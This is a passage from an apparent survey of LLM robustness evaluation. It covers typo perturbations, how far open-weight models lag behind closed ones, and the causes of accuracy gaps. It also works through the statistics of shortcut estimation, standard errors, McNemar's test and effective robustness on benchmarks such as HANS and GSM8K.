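Comparing one model with itself at two reasoning settings avoids most of these differences. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this with GPT-5.4 in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*. They put a typo into one word in ten by replacing a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard or swapping two adjacent letters. The table gives average accuracy in per cent on four benchmarks: BoolQ (yes/no questions about a passage), PIQA (everyday physics), HellaSwag and GSM8K.

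| Model | No typos | Neighbouring key | Swapped letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 90.8 | 81.5 | 85.8 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 90.5 | 75.8 | 81.8 |
| GPT-4o | 87.8 | 79.8 | 81.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 86.9 | 73.2 | 70.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 80.4 | 68.0 | 63.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.6 | 55.0 | 53.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 58.8 | 47.6 | 45.9 |

Wrong keys lowered GPT-5.4's score by 9.3 points without reasoning and 14.7 with it. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a long chain of reasoning carries an early misreading through more steps. The evidence is thin because they asked the closed models only 100 questions per benchmark. With wrong keys, GPT-5.4 got 326 of 400 questions right without reasoning and 303 with it. If the two sets of answers were independent, a difference this large would arise by chance in about one in twenty comparisons. The effect also varied by benchmark. With reasoning,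 the loss rose from 6 points to 23 on HellaSwag but fell from 16 to 8 on PIQA.

The typos also don't always preserve the answer, because in GSM8K they can change a number. In the problem about Natalia's clips, for example, swapping the digits of 48 gives 84 friends and a total of 126. The official answer is still 72, so a model that solves the altered problem correctly is marked wrong. Zhu and colleagues looked at questions that four open-weight models had answered correctly without typos. After characters were swapped, the models' answers became wrong in 77% of cases where the swap affected a number and in 33% of the others. Zhu and colleagues treat numbers as information that a model can't recover from the rest of the text. But some of these errors are caused by flaws in the test, which affect open-weight and closed models alike. *Brittlebench* avoids part of this problem by keeping typos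 out of equations and mathematical expressions.

The open-weight models in the table lost more from swapped letters than the closed ones, but they have only 7 to 9 billion parameters. Zhu and colleagues also tested the larger Llama 3.3 70B on 100 questions each from BoolQ and GSM8K. With wrong-key typos, it lost one point on each benchmark, while GPT-5.4 without reasoning lost 11 points on BoolQ and 4 on GSM8K. The Llama model lost 5 points on a separate sample from GSM8K, so the exact figures are uncertain. Still, this comparison provides no evidence that having public weights makes a model worse at handling typos.

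Open weights also let researchers test why typos lower accuracy. A misspelled word breaks into unusual tokens, and models give these tokens too much attention. Zhu and colleagues gave four open-weight models the attention pattern from the clean text but left the damaged tokens in place, and accuracy fell further. When they restored both the attention and the tokens' numerical representations, three of the four models regained 45% to 71% of the accuracy they had lost. Nobody outside OpenAI can run this experiment on GPT-5.4, so the explanation for its larger loss with reasoning remains a guess.

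### What else differs between the two groups

The open-weight models in these studies are much smaller than the best available. The largest in the AIME study has 120 billion parameters, while Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion (Shen, 2026, *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*). Researchers often choose models that fit on their own computers. For example, *LANTERN* (Kodavali and Singh, 2026) tested the effects of typos and altered answer options only on open-weight models, with 2 to 13 billion parameters. Makers of closed models mostly don't publish their models' sizes, so nobody can exactly match open-weight and closed models by size.

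The five open-weight models in the AIME study are also older than the three closed ones, dating from 2025 rather than 2026. Training budgets probably differ too, and training data may as well. *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (Interconnects newsletter, 2026) suggests that closed labs may be able to train directly on user feedback. Such training could make a model more used to misspelled and oddly formatted requests.

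A closed model is also tested with the rest of its maker's service, which may include hidden instructions, safety filters and tools. Claude's refusals may come from a safety filter. Golikov and colleagues point to leaked prompts from Antigravity, Google's system for running AI agents, which suggest that it divides long jobs into separate tasks to keep earlier work from interfering. Gemini may not use anything similar when it answers a single question, but an outside tester cannot check. The software around open-weight models can vary too, because different hosts may run the same weights with different settings or at lower numerical precision.

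### How far behind open-weight models are

The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by a few months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this lag with an index that combines many benchmarks, counting the days since a publicly available closed model first reached an open-weight model's score. On December 3, 2026, the lag was 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best overall, and 177 days for Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model. Labs may have reached the same scores earlier with models they had not released.

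Estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones depend on the skill tested. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the lag was 6 to 7 months in cyber capabilities in October 2026 and about 7 months on a furniture assembly test in September. On Epoch AI's overall index, the lag averaged four months between January and May. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on its cyber tests as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. The lag had been 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

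These lags are shorter than some of the age differences between models in the robustness studies. The distilled DeepSeek model in the AIME study came out in January 2025, roughly a year or more before the closed models in the same test. Its low scores may therefore reflect its age as much as its open weights.

The lag also depends on whether the test questions are public. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds open models 4 to 6 months behind on public ones but 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. This could be because public questions leaked into the training data of open-weight models more often, or because developers tuned these models more closely to familiar benchmarks. But the private benchmarks may also test different skills, in which closed models have a larger lead. To separate these explanations, researchers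 would need public and private questions of the same kind and difficulty, such as those in GSM8K and GSM1k.

### What a fair comparison would match

A fair test would start with models that do about equally well on ordinary questions. On Raschka's index, Kimi K3.1 Pro scores about the same as Claude Fable 5.1, and Ergo about the same as Claude Fable 5, so these may be suitable pairs. Testers could then give both models in a pair the same altered questions and a similar reasoning budget, with a token limit high enough that few answers reach it. They would need to report refusals, cut-off answers and badly formatted answers separately from wrong ones. Repeating the original questions would show how often answers change by chance.

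Matching models on ordinary scores matters because a model that starts near 100% can lose more points. *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026) tested whether models can predict a program's output from original and altered inputs. GPT-5.2 scored 99% on the original inputs and lost about 20% on the altered ones, while four other models did better on the altered inputs. GPT-5.2 was thus much less stable, but its score of about 80% on the altered inputs was still higher than the 67% that the best open-source model scored on the originals.

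*MAWILE* (2026) comes closer to a fair comparison because it includes a recent open-weight model from DeepSeek. It tests how accurately models judge other models' answers, and how often they change their verdict after an edit that preserves the meaning. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was more accurate than the closed GPT-5.6 Luna and the small open-weight Gemma 3 4B, but which model was most stable depended on the task. On MT-Bench, a set of conversations, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed about 12% of its verdicts, compared with 6% for GPT-5.6 Luna and under 3% for Gemma. On GSM8K and a set of web-search answers, the order reversed, with the DeepSeek model the most stable and Gemma the least.

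Kimi K3 also appears in *MAWILE*, but only as one of two models that wrote the altered items. In Ren and colleagues' audit of hacked solutions, Kimi K3 had the highest derivation-adjusted accuracy of eleven models, so there is little reason to assume that large open-weight models rely more on shortcuts. Nobody seems to have tested it or its successor on altered questions against a closed model of equal overall ability.

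## What an accuracy gap can and cannot show

An accuracy gap is the standard score minus the challenge score, so anything that raises the first or lowers the second widens it. Reliance on a shortcut is one of seven common causes, and each has its own check.

| Cause | Effect on the gap | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut use | The rule gives wrong answers on conflicting items | Compare supporting and conflicting items that are otherwise alike, and see whether the wrong answers are the ones the rule would give |
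| Harder items | Everyone makes more mistakes on the challenge set | Have people answer both sets |
| Wrong labels | Right answers count as mistakes | Have experts relabel a random sample of both sets without seeing the model's answers |
| Different chance levels | Guessing scores 33% with three labels and 50% with two | Use the same labels in both sets, or measure each score from its own chance level |
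| Refusals and cut-off answers | Missing answers count as wrong | Count them separately and raise the length limit |
| Contamination of the standard set | Leaked answers raise the standard score | Write new questions of the same kind and difficulty, and keep them private |
| Sampling noise | The gap varies with the choice of items and from run to run | Calculate the standard error and ask the original questions twice |

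An accuracy gap can have several causes at once, and both the standard and challenge sets have to be checked for them. Suppose a model gets 880 of 1,000 standard items right and 680 of 1,000 challenge items, a gap of 20 points. It refused 60 of the challenge items and failed another 50 because their official answers are wrong. Without these 110 items, its challenge score is 680 out of 890, or 76.4%, and the gap falls to 11.6 points. But if it also failed 20 standard items because their official answers are wrong, removing those raises its standard score to 89.8% and the gap to 13.4 points.

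If people also score 5 points lower on the challenge set, difficulty probably explains part of the remaining gap. But subtracting those 5 points from the gap would be wrong, because different things may be hard for people and for models.

### How often a model follows a shortcut

Scores on supporting and conflicting items give a rough estimate of how often a model uses a shortcut. Take a test with two labels, such as HANS, and suppose that the model follows the shortcut on a share $s$ of the items. On the others, it is right with probability $a$. The shortcut is always right on supporting items and always wrong on conflicting ones, so the expected scores are

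$$\text{supporting}=s+(1-s)\,a,\qquad \text{conflicting}=(1-s)\,a.$$

The difference between the two scores is $s$, and dividing the conflicting score by $1-s$ gives $a$.

In the Shortcut Suite, GPT-4 got 96.7% of the supporting constituent pairs right and 80.0% of the conflicting ones. It would get these scores if it followed the constituent rule on about one pair in six ($s=0.17$) and judged 96% of the others correctly ($a=0.96$).

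Llama 2 13B scored 95.9% on the supporting pairs and 0.8% on the conflicting ones, which gives $s=0.95$ and $a=0.16$. That value of $a$ is implausibly low, since guessing between two labels would give 0.5. It is estimated from only 5% of the answers, but it is also a sign that the formula fits this model badly. Llama answered "entailment" on 95.9% of the supporting pairs and 99.2% of the conflicting ones, so it did not distinguish between them.

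The formula assumes that the two kinds of item are equally hard apart from the shortcut. If the model's accuracy without the shortcut is $a_1$ on supporting items and $a_2$ on conflicting ones, the difference between its scores becomes

$$s+(1-s)(a_1-a_2).$$

The conflicting pairs could therefore have been harder for GPT-4 even if it used no shortcut. People did about equally well on both halves of HANS, which makes this less likely.

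### Separating a shortcut from response bias

A model that answers "entailment" for a share $r$ of all pairs, regardless of their content, produces the same pattern, and its expected scores follow the same formulas with $r$ in place of $s$. HANS alone can't separate the two explanations because every hypothesis in it reuses words from the premise.

Distinguishing a shortcut from response bias requires control pairs whose sentences share few words, with some entailed and some not. For the premise "The judge hired the lawyer", an entailed control hypothesis could be "Someone employed an attorney", and one that is not entailed could be "An attorney employed someone". The table shows the expected scores, in per cent, if GPT-4's results came entirely from a shortcut or entirely from response bias.

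| Explanation | Shared words, entailed | Shared words, not entailed | Few shared words, entailed | Few shared words, not entailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut, $s=0.17$ | 97 | 80 | 96 | 96 |
| Response bias, $r=0.17$ | 97 | 80 | 97 | 80 |

If both affect accuracy, the accuracy difference between entailed and non-entailed control pairs is $r$, and the difference on the HANS pairs is $r+(1-r)s$. For example, if GPT-4 scored 5 points higher on entailed control pairs than on non-entailed ones, the estimate of $s$ would fall from 0.17 to 0.12.

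Yuan and colleagues did not run such controls, but some of their other results partly substitute for them. On the lexical overlap pairs, which use similar vocabulary and the same prompt, GPT-4 correctly answered 96.7% of the supporting pairs and all of the conflicting ones. A general preference for "entailment" would have lowered its score on those conflicting pairs too. Its errors on constituent pairs therefore probably come from the constituent rule or from difficulty with particular sentence structures.

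Yuan and colleagues observed that Llama 2 13B generally preferred "entailment" on the standard set, but this preference can't explain its whole result. The model got 54.3% of the standard pairs right, and only 33.3% of those pairs are entailed. So at least 21 percentage points of its accuracy came from the other two labels, which means it avoided "entailment" on at least 31% of the non-entailed standard pairs. On the conflicting constituent pairs, it avoided "entailment" only 0.8% of the time, so something about those pairs made it give that answer even more often.

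### Standard errors

When a model gets a share $p$ of $n$ items right, the standard error of its score is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions as a random sample from a much larger pool, so the standard error describes how much the score would vary with other samples. For two sets of different items, the standard error of the gap is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n_1}+\frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n_2}}.$$

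If a model scores 85% on a standard benchmark and 75% on an adversarial one, with 150 items in each, the standard error of the 10-point gap is 4.6 points. The 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, so the true gap could be from 1 to 19 points. With 3,000 items in each set, the standard error falls to 1.0 point and the interval runs from 8 to 12 points.

If GPT-4 answered 150 constituent pairs of each kind, as seems likely from its scores, the same calculation gives an interval of 0.10 to 0.24 for its $s$.

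A challenge set made by altering the standard items allows a more precise comparison, because each original has a matching altered version. Suppose a model answers 150 such pairs of questions as follows:

| | Altered version right | Altered version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Original right | 112 | 16 |
| Original wrong | 4 | 18 |

The model gets 128 originals right (85.3%) and 116 altered versions (77.3%), a gap of 8 percentage points. If we ignore the pairing, the standard error is 4.5 points and the gap is not statistically significant. But only 20 results changed between versions, 16 from right to wrong and 4 from wrong to right. If the alteration made no difference, we would expect about as many changes in each direction.

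McNemar's test measures how unusual such a split is. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) uses it to compare two ways of scoring the same model on the same items, with the formula

$$\chi^2=\frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c}.$$

Here $b$ is the number of items the model gets right only in the first measurement, and $c$ is the number it gets right only in the second. With $b=16$ and $c=4$, the result is 6.05, above the usual threshold of 3.84. By exact calculation, 20 fair coin tosses would split at least this unevenly about once in 85 attempts.

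In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) use a one-sided version of this test to detect whether compressing a model has damaged it. They calculate that if both models score about 50% and disagree on 10% of the items, ignoring the pairing makes the standard error 2.2 times too large. Pairing reduces the standard error only when many of the same items are easy or hard in both measurements. MultiNLI and HANS contain different sentences, so their items can't be paired. The Shortcut Suite's negation, position and style sets could be paired with its standard set, but Yuan and colleagues report only total scores.

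Items that resemble one another can make a standard error too small. In DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found a standard error of 1.34 points after accounting for the shared passages, compared with 0.44 without. HANS has a similar problem, because the Shortcut Suite's 1,500 conflicting pairs for each rule come from only five templates. If the results within a group of $m$ items have an average correlation of $c$, the variance grows by a factor of

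$$1+(m-1)\,c.$$

With 300 pairs per template and a correlation of only 0.1, this factor is about 31, so the 1,500 pairs carry as much information as about 49 independent ones. A large set like this can measure performance on its own templates precisely but provide little evidence about performance on other sentences.

Answers can also vary between runs. *evalci* (2026) notes that one model's score can change between two runs by more than the reported difference between two models. Repeating the questions and averaging the results reduces this noise. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) puts the standard error of a paired comparison on a test of 164 programming problems at about 4 points without averaging and 1 to 2 points with it.

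### Comparing models of different ability

Even without sampling error, absolute and relative drops in accuracy can rank models differently. On the Shortcut Suite's position set, GPT-4 fell from 85.6% to 67.4% and GPT-3.5 from 56.7% to 43.3%. GPT-4 lost more percentage points (18.2 versus 13.4), but GPT-3.5 lost a larger share of its initial accuracy (24% versus 21%).

| Measure | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Larger drop |
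|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points lost | 18.2 | 13.4 | GPT-4 |
| Share of the standard score lost | 21% | 24% | GPT-3.5 |
| Share of the distance above chance lost | 35% | 57% | GPT-3.5 |

Comparing the number of errors gives yet another result. GPT-4 made 2.3 times as many errors on the position set as on the standard set, while GPT-3.5 made only 1.3 times as many.

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, discuss a related problem. Suppose one model falls from 80% to 75% on new images and another falls from 90% to 76%. The second has the higher score on the new images, but only because it started higher. They therefore ask how a model compares with others of the same standard accuracy. A curve fitted to many ordinary models gives the expected challenge score $\beta(x)$ for a standard score $x$, and a model's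 effective robustness is

$$\rho=\text{challenge score}-\beta(\text{standard score}).$$

They fit the curve as a straight line after converting scores to log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, since percentages can't go above 100. Suppose, as an invented example, that the challenge set lowers every ordinary model's log-odds by 1:

| Standard score | Expected challenge score | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|
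| 70% | 46.2% | 23.8 |
| 80% | 59.5% | 20.5 |
| 90% | 76.8% | 13.2 |
| 95% | 87.5% | 7.5 |
| 98% | 94.7% | 3.3 |

The gap shrinks from 24 points to 3 even though every model in the table has an effective robustness of zero. A smaller gap in a newer generation of models may therefore reflect only general improvement. Ranking models by effective robustness instead of by gap can also reverse their order. A model that scores 90% on the standard benchmark and 80% on the adversarial one is 3.2 points above the curve, while a model that scores 95% and 86% has a smaller gap but is 1.5 points below the curve.

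Taori and colleagues tested 204 image models and found that most methods meant to improve robustness gave little or no effective robustness to natural changes in the data. Training on much more data sometimes helped, but even the best such model reduced the drop on one new test set only from 8.6 points to 7.5. They also warn that a method can raise effective robustness while lowering both scores, so they separately measure whether it improves the challenge score.

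This comparison works only if standard scores predict challenge scores. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) found a close relationship between the two on many image datasets, and cites earlier work that found one on a new version of the reading test SQuAD. But on images of tissue from a new hospital, models with 95% standard accuracy scored anywhere from about 50% to 95%. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy data and irrelevant features can reverse the relationship, so that models with higher standard scores do worse on the challenge set.

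The Shortcut Suite's main comparison has only eight models, too few for a reliable trend but enough for an illustration. A straight line fitted to the other seven models' standard and position-set scores predicts a position-set score of 65% for GPT-4, which scored 67.4%. GPT-4's 18-point gap is therefore no larger than expected from its high standard score. GPT-3.5 scored about 5 points below the line.

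GPT-4 may still have relied on shortcuts. Effective robustness compares a model with its peers, so if they all rely on the same shortcut, the expected score already reflects the accuracy lost to it.

### Test sets built to defeat a model

A trend across models is especially hard to interpret when the challenge set's makers used one of those models to choose the items. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, argue that collecting examples on which current models fail is neither necessary nor sufficient for a useful benchmark. Tests made of such examples reward a new model for making different errors from the old one, even if it makes as many. They can also leave out whole skills that the old model has mastered, so a new model could lack those skills and its score would not change.

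Phang and colleagues tested this concern by filtering four datasets against each of 18 models. Most models had scored between 80% and 90% on MultiNLI, but after filtering against the strongest one, none scored above 45%. The models' ranking also became unstable, partly because the remaining scores were so close that a few items could change the order. When Phang and colleagues filtered a dataset against a model, a separately trained copy of that model usually fell several places in the ranking and never rose.

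The filtered sets also contained more items on which human annotators disagreed. Annotators can disagree because an item is difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled. For example, Bowman and Dahl note that English speakers can reasonably disagree about whether "Ed ate a burrito" entails "Ed ate a sandwich". A model's failure on such an item is poor evidence that it used a shortcut.

The meaning of a below-chance score also depends on how the researchers chose the test items. McCoy and colleagues wrote the HANS templates without checking which pairs BERT would fail, so BERT's score far below chance on the conflicting pairs suggests that it followed a wrong rule. RoBERTa also scored below chance on the later rounds of Adversarial NLI, but people wrote the items in those rounds to fool RoBERTa models, so selection alone could produce that result.

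Such tests can also quickly become easy, as SWAG did. Taori and colleagues found a similar pattern with images that one model had misclassified. Weaker models scored close to chance on these images, but for stronger models each extra point on the standard set came with at least 8 extra points on these images. A rapid rise on such a test may therefore show only that new models make different errors from the model used to select the examples.

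Bowman and Dahl would rather improve ordinary benchmarks, with more reliable labels and harder or more numerous questions. This becomes expensive as models improve. A few thousand items are usually enough to detect a rise from 80% to 81%, but detecting a rise from 98% to 98.1% takes about a hundred times as many.

### Performance and competence

A model that fails a fair challenge set may still have the ability being tested. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone (2020) applies a distinction from linguistics and developmental psychology between competence, which is what a person, animal or machine knows, and performance, which is what it does in a particular test. Babies, for example, have poor control of their hands and drop toys as if they knew nothing about gravity. But they look longer at objects that seem to float, so they apparently expect unsupported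 objects to fall.

Firestone recommends adjusting tests for the different limits of people and machines before drawing conclusions about competence. This can mean giving machines human limits, giving people machine limits, or adapting the task to each. In one experiment, people saw meaningless patterns that image classifiers had labelled as familiar objects, and had to choose from a short list of the classifiers' labels. They picked the same labels as the classifiers more often than chance would predict. The classifiers' answers had seemed unlike anything a person would give, but some of that apparent difference came from the classifiers' restricted choice of answers.

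Adjusting the test can also confirm that an ability is missing. Researchers taught sign language to a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, in case only the shape of its throat kept it from speaking. It learned some signs but not the grammar. Firestone describes a comparable case in which nine image networks failed to learn to tell whether two shapes were the same or different. The networks had learned other relations between shapes, and the test required only two answers, so the test format was unlikely to have caused the failure.

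Prompts that ask for reasoning make a similar adjustment for chat models. GPT-4 improved on the conflicting constituent pairs with such a prompt, which suggests that it could correctly judge many of the sentences it had got wrong with the plain prompt. Llama 2 13B gained on the conflicting pairs but lost as much on the supporting ones, so its results don't suggest a hidden ability.

Additional task demands can also mask what a model can do, as Hu and Frank show in work cited by *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*. For NLI, such demands might include an unfamiliar answer format or a choice of three labels when only two matter.

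The human baseline needs similar care. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* discusses "anthropofabulation", the bias of judging machines against an inflated idea of human ability. Crowd workers scored 76% on HANS, for example, so comparing a model with an imagined reader who scores 100% would overstate human ability.

### Failures in ordinary use

Someone who relies on a model's answers depends on its performance, whatever competence it may have. A failure that researchers found by looking for it can still affect users, and Bowman and Dahl accept that leading systems "can fail dramatically on simple test cases". How much this matters depends on how often such cases occur. If a share $q$ of the relevant inputs conflict with the shortcut, the model's accuracy on those inputs is

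$$(1-q)\times\text{supporting score}+q\times\text{conflicting score}.$$

In MultiNLI's training data, 5.5% of the pairs to which the constituent rule applies conflict with it. The Shortcut Suite scores imply that on a test with the same share of conflicting pairs, GPT-4 would be 95.8% accurate and Llama 2 13B 90.7%. If half the pairs conflicted with the rule, their accuracies would be 88.4% and 48.4%. Changing only the mix of pairs therefore widens the gap between the two models from about 5 points to 40.

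The balanced test is better for detecting the shortcut, but its score is a poor estimate of accuracy in ordinary use. Estimating that accuracy requires data on the inputs a model will receive. If people can choose inputs to make the model fail, $q$ could approach 1, and Llama's accuracy would then be close to 0.8%.

### Small gaps

A small gap may mean only that a model had little accuracy to lose. ChatGLM3-6B, for example, had a small gap in the Shortcut Suite, but its standard score was already close to chance.

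A model may also use a shortcut that the challenge set doesn't test. For example, the negation set did not reveal Llama 2 13B's failure on the conflicting constituent pairs. Training on a challenge set's templates can also close the gap, as it did for BERT on HANS, while the model still uses the shortcut on other kinds of sentences.

The gap can be zero even when a shortcut lowers the challenge score by 10 points, if leaked answers raise it by the same amount. Breaking the results down by label, or by whether the shortcut supports or conflicts with the correct answer, may reveal the shortcut, but detecting leaked answers requires new questions.

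A gap that is not statistically significant may still be large. If a model scores 85% on two separate sets of 150 items, the measured gap is zero, but the 95% confidence interval extends 8 points in either direction. With 3,000 items in each set, it extends just under 2 points. To show that a gap is negligible, researchers need to decide beforehand how large a gap would matter and then show that the whole interval lies within that limit. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses tests of this kind to check whether a model's behaviour has changed, and compares two samples from the same model to see how large a difference chance alone produces.
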